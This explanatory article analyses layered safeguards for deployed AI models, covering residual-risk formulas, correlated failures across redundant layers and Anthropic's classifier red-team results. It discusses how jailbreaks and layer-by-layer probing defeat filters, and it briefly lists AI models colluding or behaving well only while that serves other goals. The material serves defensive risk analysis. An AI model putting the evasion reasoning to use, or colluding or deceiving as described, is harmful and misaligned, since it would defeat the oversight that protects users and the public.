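# Layered safeguards in AI deployments and the question of acceptable residual risk

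## What safety layers are, and what risk remains after them

Layered safeguards are protective measures that an organisation stacks around an AI system, so that when one fails another can still prevent or limit the harm. AI developers borrowed the practice from nuclear and aerospace engineering because none of their safeguards is reliable enough alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence on AI risks, found that developers still cannot fully prevent their systems from giving users instructions for committing crimes, a well-known failure. Adding layers reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, so somebody has to decide whether to run the system despite the risk that remains.

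A safety layer is a technical or human safeguard that can prevent, detect or limit harm. Training a model to refuse certain requests is a layer, and so is having an employee read suspicious conversations. Defence in depth means using several layers so that if one fails, the others can still prevent or limit harm. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes stacking defences so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". How much protection this gives depends on whether the layers are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't make the failure of another more likely. In a common-cause failure, one underlying cause makes several layers fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this problem for the methods developers use to make AI systems behave as intended.

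A safety layer makes a miss (a false negative) when it lets a harmful request or action through, and a false block (a false positive) when it stops a harmless one. Residual risk is the risk that remains once all safeguards are in place, and an acceptance criterion is the test for deciding whether to take that risk. Two possible criteria for a fleet of driverless cars are "no more dangerous than a human driver" and "less than one expected death a year", and the same fleet could meet one but not the other.

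### Nuclear levels of defence and the Swiss cheese model

Reactor designers began with physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world, then added protections for the barriers themselves. Early versions of defence in depth had three levels: cautious design, control of operation, and engineered systems for handling accidents. IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, traces how the scheme grew to five as the industry learned from studies of severe accidents and from the disasters at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986:

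1. Prevent abnormal operation, through conservative design and high-quality construction.
2. Detect failures and bring abnormal operation back under control.
3. Control the accidents that designers planned for, using dedicated safety systems.
4. Manage severe accidents so that they do not get worse, and reduce their consequences.
5. Protect people outside the plant after a significant release, through off-site emergency response.

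Each level comes into play when the one before it fails. Prevention has priority because a plant's performance generally deteriorates once the plant departs from normal conditions, so measures that prevent the departure are more effective and more predictable than measures that deal with its results. The advisory group also treated independence between levels as a key requirement, and it said that having several working elements of defence does not justify running the plant with another one missing.

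The best-known image of layered safeguards comes from the psychologist James Reason. His article for doctors, *Human error* (2000), compared each defensive layer to a slice of Swiss cheese with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because an accident needs the holes in many slices to line up for a moment. Some holes come from active failures, which are slips and rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the system, as when operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another. Others come from latent conditions, which are decisions by designers and managers that can lie dormant for years before they combine with something else. AI systems have latent conditions too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which chatbots behaved harmfully more often when the language in use was scarce in their training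 data. A developer who trains a classifier on the same mix of languages may give it the same weakness.

*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out that the metaphor draws attention to holes lining up by chance and away from deliberate action. This weakness matters more for AI than for hospitals, because some users of a public chatbot search for the holes on purpose and tell each other what they find. Trying a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get past a model's safeguards, takes very little effort. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers got through about half the time when they had ten attempts, based on developers' figures for models released up to mid-2025. If the attempts were independent, a defence that stopped about 93% of single attempts would still let through about half of the attackers who tried ten times.

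### One request through a deployed model

Suppose someone with no laboratory training asks a commercial chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus. Two safety layers are already in place before the person types anything. The developer may have filtered the training data, using keyword lists and automated screening to remove documents about weapons development, so that the model never learned some of what the person wants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says filtering is limited because much biological knowledge serves vaccine research as well as weapons, models can piece together a dangerous answer from harmless sources, and a user can paste the missing knowledge into the conversation. The developer will also have given the model safety training, in which people or other AI systems rate its answers and the model learns to decline such requests. Safety training changes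 what the model tends to do without removing the underlying capability, so the same request may succeed if it is reworded or split into small steps that each look innocent.

The next layer is access control at sign-up. The company can check identities, which makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name. It can also reserve some functions for vetted users, so that a verified vaccine researcher can get answers about pathogens that an anonymous user cannot.

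A classifier is an automated system, smaller than the model it protects, that judges whether the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity are harmful. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical deployment with one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The input classifier checks every request, rejects those it scores as harmful and logs the incident. If the model answers a request, the output classifier reads the question and answer together and can still block the reply. Other designs need less compute. A linear probe, for example, is a very simple classifier that works from the model's internal calculations. It adds almost no delay and can detect harmful activity even when the text looks innocent, but it generalises less well to unfamiliar cases.

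Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. Lowering that threshold reduces misses but adds false blocks. A safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks on purpose to reduce misses. With a fallback, the system sends a blocked request to a less capable model, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

If the person still gets an answer, later monitoring can find it, because stored logs reveal patterns that no single message shows, such as one dangerous question split into twenty harmless-looking ones. This reduces privacy, since the company has to keep everyone's conversations in order to search them. Unclear cases go to human reviewers, who handle them better than software does but can read only a small fraction of the traffic. Incident response is what the company does once it discovers misuse. In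 the deployment that Clymer and colleagues outline, repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a warning, then a ban; a person reviews the worst cases and reports them to the authorities; and the developer retrains the model and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks.

| Layer | When it acts | What it mainly does |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Before release | Prevents, by leaving knowledge out of the model |
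| Safety training | Before release, with effect on every answer | Prevents, through refusals |
| Access control | At sign-up and login | Prevents, and limits who can reach risky functions |
| Input and output classifiers | During the conversation | Detect, and prevent when a flag triggers a block |
| Later monitoring | Afterwards, on stored logs | Detects patterns across messages |
| Human review | After a flag | Detects, by settling unclear cases |
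| Incident response | Once a miss comes to light | Limits damage, and prevents repeats |

Deployments combine these in different ways. For protection against cyber abuse, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with disruption of attackers. There is no settled way to count layers. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the research institute GovAI, maps five practices at three levels, and one of the practices is testing models before release. Bengio and colleagues count four stages, the last of which is society's ability to absorb harm. Outsiders therefore learn little from a company's report of "six layers" unless the company says what they are.

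The layered approach also depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run a copy elsewhere. *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes monitoring, access and maintenance safeguards as largely infeasible after that. The safeguards built into the model remain, but users can remove its refusals with further training.

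### Putting a number on what remains

The simplest estimate of residual risk multiplies three quantities:

*expected harm = number of harmful attempts × chance that all layers miss × severity of each success*

If people make 10,000 harmful attempts a year, the layers together miss one in 1,000, and each success does $50,000 of damage, then ten attempts a year can be expected to succeed, causing $500,000 of damage. Bans and identity checks reduce the number of attempts, while refusals and classifiers reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds. Fast incident response reduces the damage each success does, as do measures outside the AI system, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

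The formula also gives an expected loss of $500,000 a year for a single annual attempt with the same one-in-1,000 chance of success and damage of $500 million. Few regulators would treat frequent small frauds and a remote chance of catastrophe as the same risk, so an acceptance criterion based only on expected loss leaves out a difference that people care about.

Clymer and colleagues build a fuller version, in which safeguards matter mainly because they waste an attacker's time. Risk is

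*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

where *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* the expected damage from a success, *p(t)* the probability that someone who spends time *t* succeeds, and *f(t)* the distribution of how long people are willing to spend. The integral is just the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. To find out what the safeguards do to *p(t)*, the developer pays a red team, people who attack the system with permission, and measures how long they need to get a set of harmful requests answered. If a project would take 30 days with an unprotected model and evasion adds 60, an attacker now needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success, and everyone who would have given up before then falls short of it.

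The last step subtracts the risk that would exist if nobody had deployed the model. This leaves the marginal risk, which is what the system adds to the risk from existing tools. To meet the acceptance criterion, the estimated marginal risk must stay below a threshold *T*. The developer does not release a model whose estimate is above *T*, keeps testing after release, and fixes the safeguards or restricts access within a month if the estimate is on course to exceed *T*. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard took three months to push the risk past *T*, so a month was fast enough. It would be far too slow for a harm that someone can carry out in days. Clymer and colleagues call the risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, several of which come from expert judgement, including the number of attempts and the damage from each. The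 calculation is useful mostly because developers have to write down their guesses, which others can then dispute.

### Why most flags are wrong

When harmful conversations are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one in 100,000 of a chatbot's conversations is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of the harmful conversations but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In ten million conversations, 100 would be harmful, and the detector would catch 95 of them and miss five. It would also flag 99,999 of the 9,999,900 harmless conversations, so only about one in a thousand of its roughly 100,100 flags would be correct.

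Most flags are wrong because harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones, not because the detector is faulty. Even a small error rate on the harmless conversations produces far more false flags than correct ones. Catching all 100 harmful conversations would hardly change the share of correct flags. For half of the flags to be correct, the rate of false blocks would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 100,000.

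The operator's response to a flag therefore matters a great deal. If each flag triggers a block, about 1,050 harmless conversations are interrupted for every harmful one stopped. If a person spends two minutes on each flag, review takes more than 3,300 hours. Operators can instead run a second, more careful check on the flagged conversations only. If that check had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, about 1,000 false flags and 90 correct ones would remain, so about one in twelve of the conversations sent to a reviewer would be harmful. The second check would also miss five harmful conversations that the detector had caught.

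### Deciding what to accept

Security engineers recognise four ways to respond to a risk: eliminate it, mitigate it, transfer it to someone else, or accept it. Shostack (2026) argues in *Defenses* that engineers should start with technical defences and manage the remaining risk only where those are not feasible. AI developers follow roughly that order. They test what a model can do, add safeguards if it crosses a danger threshold, and then judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.

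Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable is the least developed part of the process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that companies often set their risk tolerance implicitly, through their policies and practices, and that their safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits used in aviation and nuclear power. It also found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Some companies consider only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available. This is partly reasonable, since blocking information that a library already offers protects nobody. But a developer that compares its model with those already on the market gets a looser limit each time a competitor releases something more dangerous.

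Anyone who deploys such a system must decide how many layers to use, how much of a burden those layers may impose and who should bear it, and how much remaining risk is acceptable.

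## How much protection another layer adds

If one safety layer misses 10% of harmful requests and a second layer misses 10% of whatever gets past the first, the two together miss 1%. More generally, *n* independent layers that each miss a share *p* of harmful requests together miss *pⁿ*. Ten such layers with a 10% miss rate would let through one harmful request in ten billion. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* uses these numbers to explain the appeal of defence in depth, then describes the opposite extreme, in which all ten layers fail in exactly the same circumstances and together miss 10%, the same as a single layer.

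Real stacks fall somewhere between these extremes, so the value of another layer depends on how often it fails when the others have already failed. Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, and their experiment on it is still the best place to start.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, this method or a two-version form of it was already in use. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, and on the Swedish railways around Gothenburg the signals turned red if the outputs of two programs differed. Some advocates argued that each version could be less reliable than usual because the voting would make up for it. All this assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight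 and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data, check fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each program, because a shared set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 output values with those of a heavily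 tested reference program and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the figures, estimates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would be expected to share less than one failure.

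The students had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in pure mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. About half the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. Experience did not help much either, as the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several of the shared faults.

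The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had worked for less than a year outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs and did not show N-version programming to be useless. It did show that such a system may be less reliable than one would calculate by multiplying the failure probabilities of its versions.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI systems as the programmers. The study used five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. These 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the shared failures came from one geometric shortcut. The programs had to determine whether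 three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the programming language made little difference, since programs in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three, across all 17,296 possible trios. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. The worst trio failed 419 times, about as often as a typical faulty program alone, because its members shared the same fault and voting could not remove it.

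### Why separate work produces shared failures

An explanation already existed when Knight and Leveson published. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, started from the observation that some inputs are harder than others. Let *θ(x)* be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both fail on that input is *θ(x)²*. Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

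*P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)*

where *p* is the average failure rate and *Var(θ)* measures how much difficulty varies from one input to another. A variance can't be negative, so two separately written programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The two figures agree only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

They gave an example with coins. Suppose two similar coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, not the 0.25 expected if they were independent. Neither coin affects the other, but seeing one land tails makes it a little more likely that the condition favours tails. In the same way, one program's failure is evidence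 that the input was hard.

The effect can be large when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average once in 5,000 inputs. They calculated that a voting system would need five versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion if the versions failed independently, but seventeen if difficulty varied across inputs in a way that they considered reasonable. They also constructed cases in which adding versions raised the failure rate, because when most programmers get an input wrong, more versions make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

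Unlike in a vote, any one layer of safeguards can usually block a request, so adding a layer cannot raise the miss rate by arithmetic alone. Variation in how hard requests are to catch still matters as much as it does in a vote. Suppose a filter misses 1% of plainly worded harmful requests and 91% of disguised ones, and a tenth of harmful requests are disguised. Its overall miss rate is 10%. A second filter, built separately but along the same lines, would have the same strengths and weaknesses. Together they would miss 8.3% of harmful requests, rather than the 1% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

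### Why a different layer can beat a better copy

Littlewood and Miller replied in 1989 with *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Eckhardt and Lee had assumed that all the versions come from the same population of programmers using the same methods. If the methods differ, an input that is hard for one version may be easy for another. The formula becomes

*P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)*

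where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two average failure rates and the last term, the covariance, measures whether the same inputs are hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be zero or negative. If it is negative, so that each method does well where the other does badly, the pair fails together less often than two independent versions would.

The table below shows how much this can matter. The imaginary filter is always the first layer, and each row is a candidate for the second. The different kind of layer might be an identity check, which doesn't examine the request and so isn't affected by its wording.

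| Second layer | Misses of plain requests | Misses of disguised requests | Overall misses, alone | Both layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind, equally good | 1% | 91% | 10% | 8.3% |
| Same kind, twice as good | 0.5% | 45.5% | 5% | 4.1% |
| Different kind, equally good | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Different kind, half as good | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2.0% |

The last layer misses four times as much as the improved copy when each works alone, but half as much gets through when it is the layer added to the original filter. A developer who tests candidate layers one at a time and picks the one with the best score would therefore pick the improved copy, which adds less protection.

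Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, extended the model to hardware. He proved that if an engineer knows two kinds of component differ, but has no reason to think a pair of one kind is more reliable than a pair of the other, a mixed pair is more reliable on average. In a worked example with invented data, the mixed pair failed 6.6% of the time, against 9.1% and 7.6% for the two matched pairs. The rate would have been 2.9% if failures were independent, so diversity removed only some of the extra failures caused by dependence. Littlewood expected negative covariance to be very rare in practice, and noted that a matched pair can be the better choice once an engineer knows which components do best in the conditions at hand.

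The layers also have to differ in a way that bears on what makes the inputs hard. Ron and colleagues varied the programming language, the model and the tool, but many of their programs still chose the wrong circle because the hard part was the geometry.

### The floor under the miss rate

Engineers often put the overlap into a single number. The beta factor, *β*, is the share of each layer's failures that come from a cause common to all the layers. If each layer misses a share *p* of harmful requests, then *βp* is the share that all of them miss together for the common reason. The remaining misses, *(1−β)p* for each layer, are independent and multiply as before. To a close approximation, the share of harmful requests that gets past *n* layers is therefore

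*βp + ((1−β)p)ⁿ*

Only the second term shrinks as layers are added. With *p* = 10% and *β* = 10%, the first term is 1%, so the miss rate cannot fall below 1% however many layers are added. The last column of the table shows the share of harmless requests blocked, assuming each layer independently blocks 1% of them. A harmless request gets through only if every layer passes it, so the share blocked is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

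| Layers | Harmful requests missed, independent layers | Harmful requests missed, 10% common cause | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% | 4.9% |

The second layer removes more than four-fifths of the misses. The fourth and fifth remove almost none, but each still blocks harmless requests at nearly the same rate as the first. Reducing common-cause failures helps more than adding these later layers. With *β* at 5%, three layers miss about 0.6%, which is lower than any number of layers could achieve with *β* at 10%.

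A *β* of 10% is not pessimistic. Littlewood cites work on redundant hardware in which *β* ranged from 7% to 40% in the available data. In one example from that work, a system works as long as two of its three components do, and it has to fail less than once in a thousand demands. Components that fail 1.8% of the time would be good enough if their failures were independent, but with realistic common causes they have to fail less than 0.5% of the time.

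The formula simplifies Eckhardt and Lee's model by assuming that every layer misses the same small set of requests and that all other requests are equally difficult. It also treats *β* as fixed, and Littlewood doubted that this is safe. If testing mostly finds faults peculiar to one layer, better layers will have fewer failures but share a larger proportion of them, so halving *p* would lower the floor by less than half.

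Testing the layers one at a time cannot measure *β*, and testing them together takes an enormous number of trials when joint failures are rare. Suppose two layers each miss one attack in a thousand. To show with 95% confidence that the pair misses no more than one in a million, a developer would have to run about three million attacks without a joint miss. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

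### When to stop adding layers

Another layer is worth adding as long as the harm it averts exceeds the cost of its false blocks, its delay and its operation. In symbols, the developer adds a layer if

*a × Δm × D > b × Δf × c + K*

where *a* is the number of harmful attempts a year, *Δm* the fall in the joint miss rate and *D* the damage from each success. On the other side, *b* is the number of harmless requests, *Δf* the rise in the share of them blocked, *c* the cost of one false block and *K* the yearly cost of delay and operation.

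The earlier example of expected harm assumed 10,000 harmful attempts a year and $50,000 of damage from each success. Suppose there are also 100 million harmless requests a year, each false block costs a dollar in wasted time and lost business, and each layer costs $500,000 in delay and operation. With the common-cause figures from the table, a second layer prevents about 819 successful attempts, avoiding $41 million in damage. A third prevents about 74, avoiding $3.7 million, at a cost of roughly $1.5 million. A fourth would prevent fewer than seven, avoiding about $330,000, and would cost as much as the third, so the developer should stop at three.

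Wrongly assuming that the layers fail independently would hardly have changed this decision, because a fourth independent layer would have stopped only nine more attempts a year. But the assumption would have led the developer to underestimate the remaining risk. Three independent layers let through ten attempts a year. If 10% of each layer's failures have a common cause, three layers let through 107, which do $5.4 million of damage.

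Because of that remainder, a different kind of layer can still be worth adding after the third copy. Even a mediocre one that misses half of everything the others let through would avert about 54 successes, worth $2.7 million, and would pass the test that the fourth copy failed. It would tend to add more false blocks than another copy, though, because near-identical filters mostly stop the same harmless requests, while a layer that works on another principle will wrongly block different ones.

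The hardest numbers to estimate are those for how much harm each kind of error does. A false block does little harm when someone is idly curious and a great deal when a doctor needs an answer in an emergency, and the people who lose a useful answer are usually not the people the block protects. The rule also weighs a layer's benefits against its drawbacks but doesn't test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer can find that no available layer is worth adding and still be above the limit set by the acceptance criterion. The developer then has to choose between finding a different kind of layer and not running the system.

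### How much AI safeguards overlap

No published *β* exists for a stack of AI safeguards, but two kinds of evidence bear on it. One is theoretical. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, the philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions under which such techniques might fail:

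- developers are unwilling to accept the loss of performance or the expense that safety requires;
- AI capabilities become extreme, or advance in sudden jumps;
- models learn early in training to behave well only for as long as it serves other goals;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, produces bad behaviour in many other areas;
- checking an answer is not much easier than producing it;
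- safety training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Failure conditions that apply, of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the answers they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
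| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers locate and alter the internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and a stronger one learns from the combined work | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

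The first three techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train their models. All five conditions that make human feedback fail also make the other two fail, so stacking the three gives a company no protection against any of the five. Debate and representation engineering are a much better pair in theory, because each works under most of the conditions where the other fails. Only dangerous generalisation makes both fail, and it does the same to every other technique in the comparison except Scientist AI. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses are also the expensive ones, which Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to pay for.

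This is an analysis of arguments, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory and highly uncertain. They gave a yes-or-no judgment on whether each condition creates a non-negligible chance of failure. Two techniques can therefore share a weakness in the table and still fail at different times, and nobody could calculate a *β* from it. Some entries are also debatable. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the accompanying text that it may be prone to both. The comparison also leaves out monitoring and other controls that work after training, which are the layers most likely to differ from the training methods.

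The other evidence is empirical and concerns language models. It matters because developers often use one model to check another, as a classifier, monitor or judge. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.59 among different small models making rough estimates of quantities.

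A standard formula converts such a correlation, *r*, into the number of independent opinions that *n* correlated ones are worth:

*n / (1 + (n−1)r)*

Thirty estimates with a correlation of 0.59 are worth 1.65 independent ones. By the same formula, the three forecasters are worth about 1.2.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found the same tendency between models from different companies on a small set of difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and one of the Claude models both got 14 of the questions wrong and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of them, compared with about five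 expected by chance.

In the Colombian test, at least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A vote can discard a correct answer that only a few models give. A stack in which any layer can block needs only one layer to catch a problem, but it also includes every layer's false blocks. All fifteen models were wrong on the remaining 1.6% of the questions, or about one in 60. If the models had been independent and each wrong half the time, this would have happened on about one question in 33,000.

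These experiments measured forecasts, estimates and exam answers. None tested whether two classifiers miss the same jailbreak, and a classifier trained for one narrow job may make different errors from other models. But given these results, developers shouldn't assume by default that any two layers built from language models fail independently. They should have to show that a second model catches what the first one missed.

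### The case against more layers

An extra layer can be useless and annoying, and some critics think it can also make a system less safe. After September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan responded with *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which argued that more guards may produce less security. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists three mechanisms from Sagan's argument: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

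Common-mode error becomes a greater danger as a system grows more complex, because each addition can interfere with the existing parts. An extra guard is also another person with a pass who might be working for the thieves. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. They also note that redundancy can reduce reliability by adding components that can break. An AI company that adds a monitoring system has to give it access to users' conversations, which gives an intruder something new to steal.

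Social shirking happens when people work less carefully because they know someone else is also checking. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 90% of harmful conversations. Two equally careful and independent reviewers would together miss 1%. If each relaxes and catches only 70%, they would together miss 9%, and the company would be paying two salaries for almost the same protection as one reviewer working alone, who misses 10%.

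Overcompensation means taking more risk because the system seems safer. If a new layer cuts the miss rate to a tenth of its previous level, and the company therefore releases a model whose misuse would do ten times as much damage, the expected harm is unchanged. This is probably the mechanism most relevant to AI developers, since they add safeguards largely to release more capable models.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security force as it took on more guards, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms. That is reason to take Sagan's argument seriously, but a simulation can't measure how strong the effects are in a real organisation. In the 2026 programming experiment, by contrast, redundancy cut average failures by two-thirds despite shared faults. But those programs could not shirk or become overconfident, so the result is weak evidence about human reviewers and managers.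 Good management can limit some of the damage. A company can make one person accountable for each layer's misses, keep reviewers from knowing whether a colleague has already seen a case, and test each layer with the others switched off. Knight and Leveson also recommended learning from hardware designers, who look systematically for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them.

Attackers are a more serious problem for AI because they undermine the averages that all the formulas rely on. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive at random, but an attacker who has found a kind of input that is hard for every layer will send only that kind. In the filter example, once attackers learn that disguised requests work, the first filter's miss rate rises from 10% to 91%. Adding an equally good copy lowers it only to 83%. Adding the layer that is unaffected by wording lowers it to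 9%, so diversity helps even more against an attacker than against random inputs, at least until the attacker finds a way round the new layer too.

Attackers also benefit if they can tell which layer stopped them. Suppose one trick in a hundred defeats each of three layers, and the tricks can be combined in a single prompt. An attacker who sees only a refusal may have to try about a million combinations, while one who can see which layer blocked the prompt can defeat the layers one at a time, in about 300 attempts. Developers can hide which layer blocked a request by giving the same response in every case, though differences in timing may still reveal it.

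The main reply to concerns about attackers is that finding an attack that works takes time and leaves traces. If a stack of safeguards misses 1.07% of fresh attempts, an attacker has about a 10% chance of success within ten tries and 66% within a hundred. Banning attackers after ten suspicious requests therefore keeps most of them out, as long as they can't return with new accounts. An identity check at sign-up makes returning harder, so it may add more protection than another filter.

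## Biology classifiers: what each added layer caught and cost

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures for several generations of its safeguards against biological and other weapons of mass destruction, from an experiment in early 2025 to a commercial product in late 2026. The figures show how much each change caught, how many harmless requests it blocked and how much computing it needed. Most of them come from Anthropic's own tests.

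### Training a filter from written rules

The method starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what a model may and may not help with. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) gives a chemical-weapons example in which the permitted topics include high-school chemistry and common medications, and the forbidden ones include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted list, the classifier blocks too many harmless requests on the same subject.

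Anthropic generates most of the training examples instead of collecting them. A model without safety training writes questions for each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. To get more examples, the developers translate and reword these, wrap them in known jailbreaks and have a model invent new attacks. They add a large pool of ordinary harmless text and train a language model to tell harmful text from harmless text. If a new danger or a new kind of false block appears, they can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the model.

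The first system had an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier read only the model's answer and updated its score with every token (a word or piece of a word), so it could cut off a harmful answer partway through.

### What the first version stopped

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to make a protected Claude model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 took an active part, and they could earn up to $15,000 for a successful report. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on these because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who gets reliable help with only some of them still cannot make one.

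An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, none of the 113 reports had succeeded on all ten questions. When the graders required full detail, the best participant succeeded on six across all their reports. The test showed that a filter could resist these attackers, but not that it would be practical to use, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service.

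The same experiment gives a rare measurement of what each layer adds. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random sample of the participants' prompts against the model with different safeguards in place:

| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

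Safety training stopped about an eighth of the attacks that would have succeeded without safeguards, the input classifier stopped about six-sevenths of the rest, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of what remained. The output classifier therefore added substantial protection beyond the input classifier, at least at settings strict enough to refuse 44% of traffic. The success rate was low even without safeguards because many participants had reworded their questions until the answers were no longer harmful.

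The better-known figures for the 2025 method come from a later system that used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4% in tests using types of attack left out of the training data. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and computing costs by 23.7%. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak in the prototype, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bounty programme for the first generation found one.

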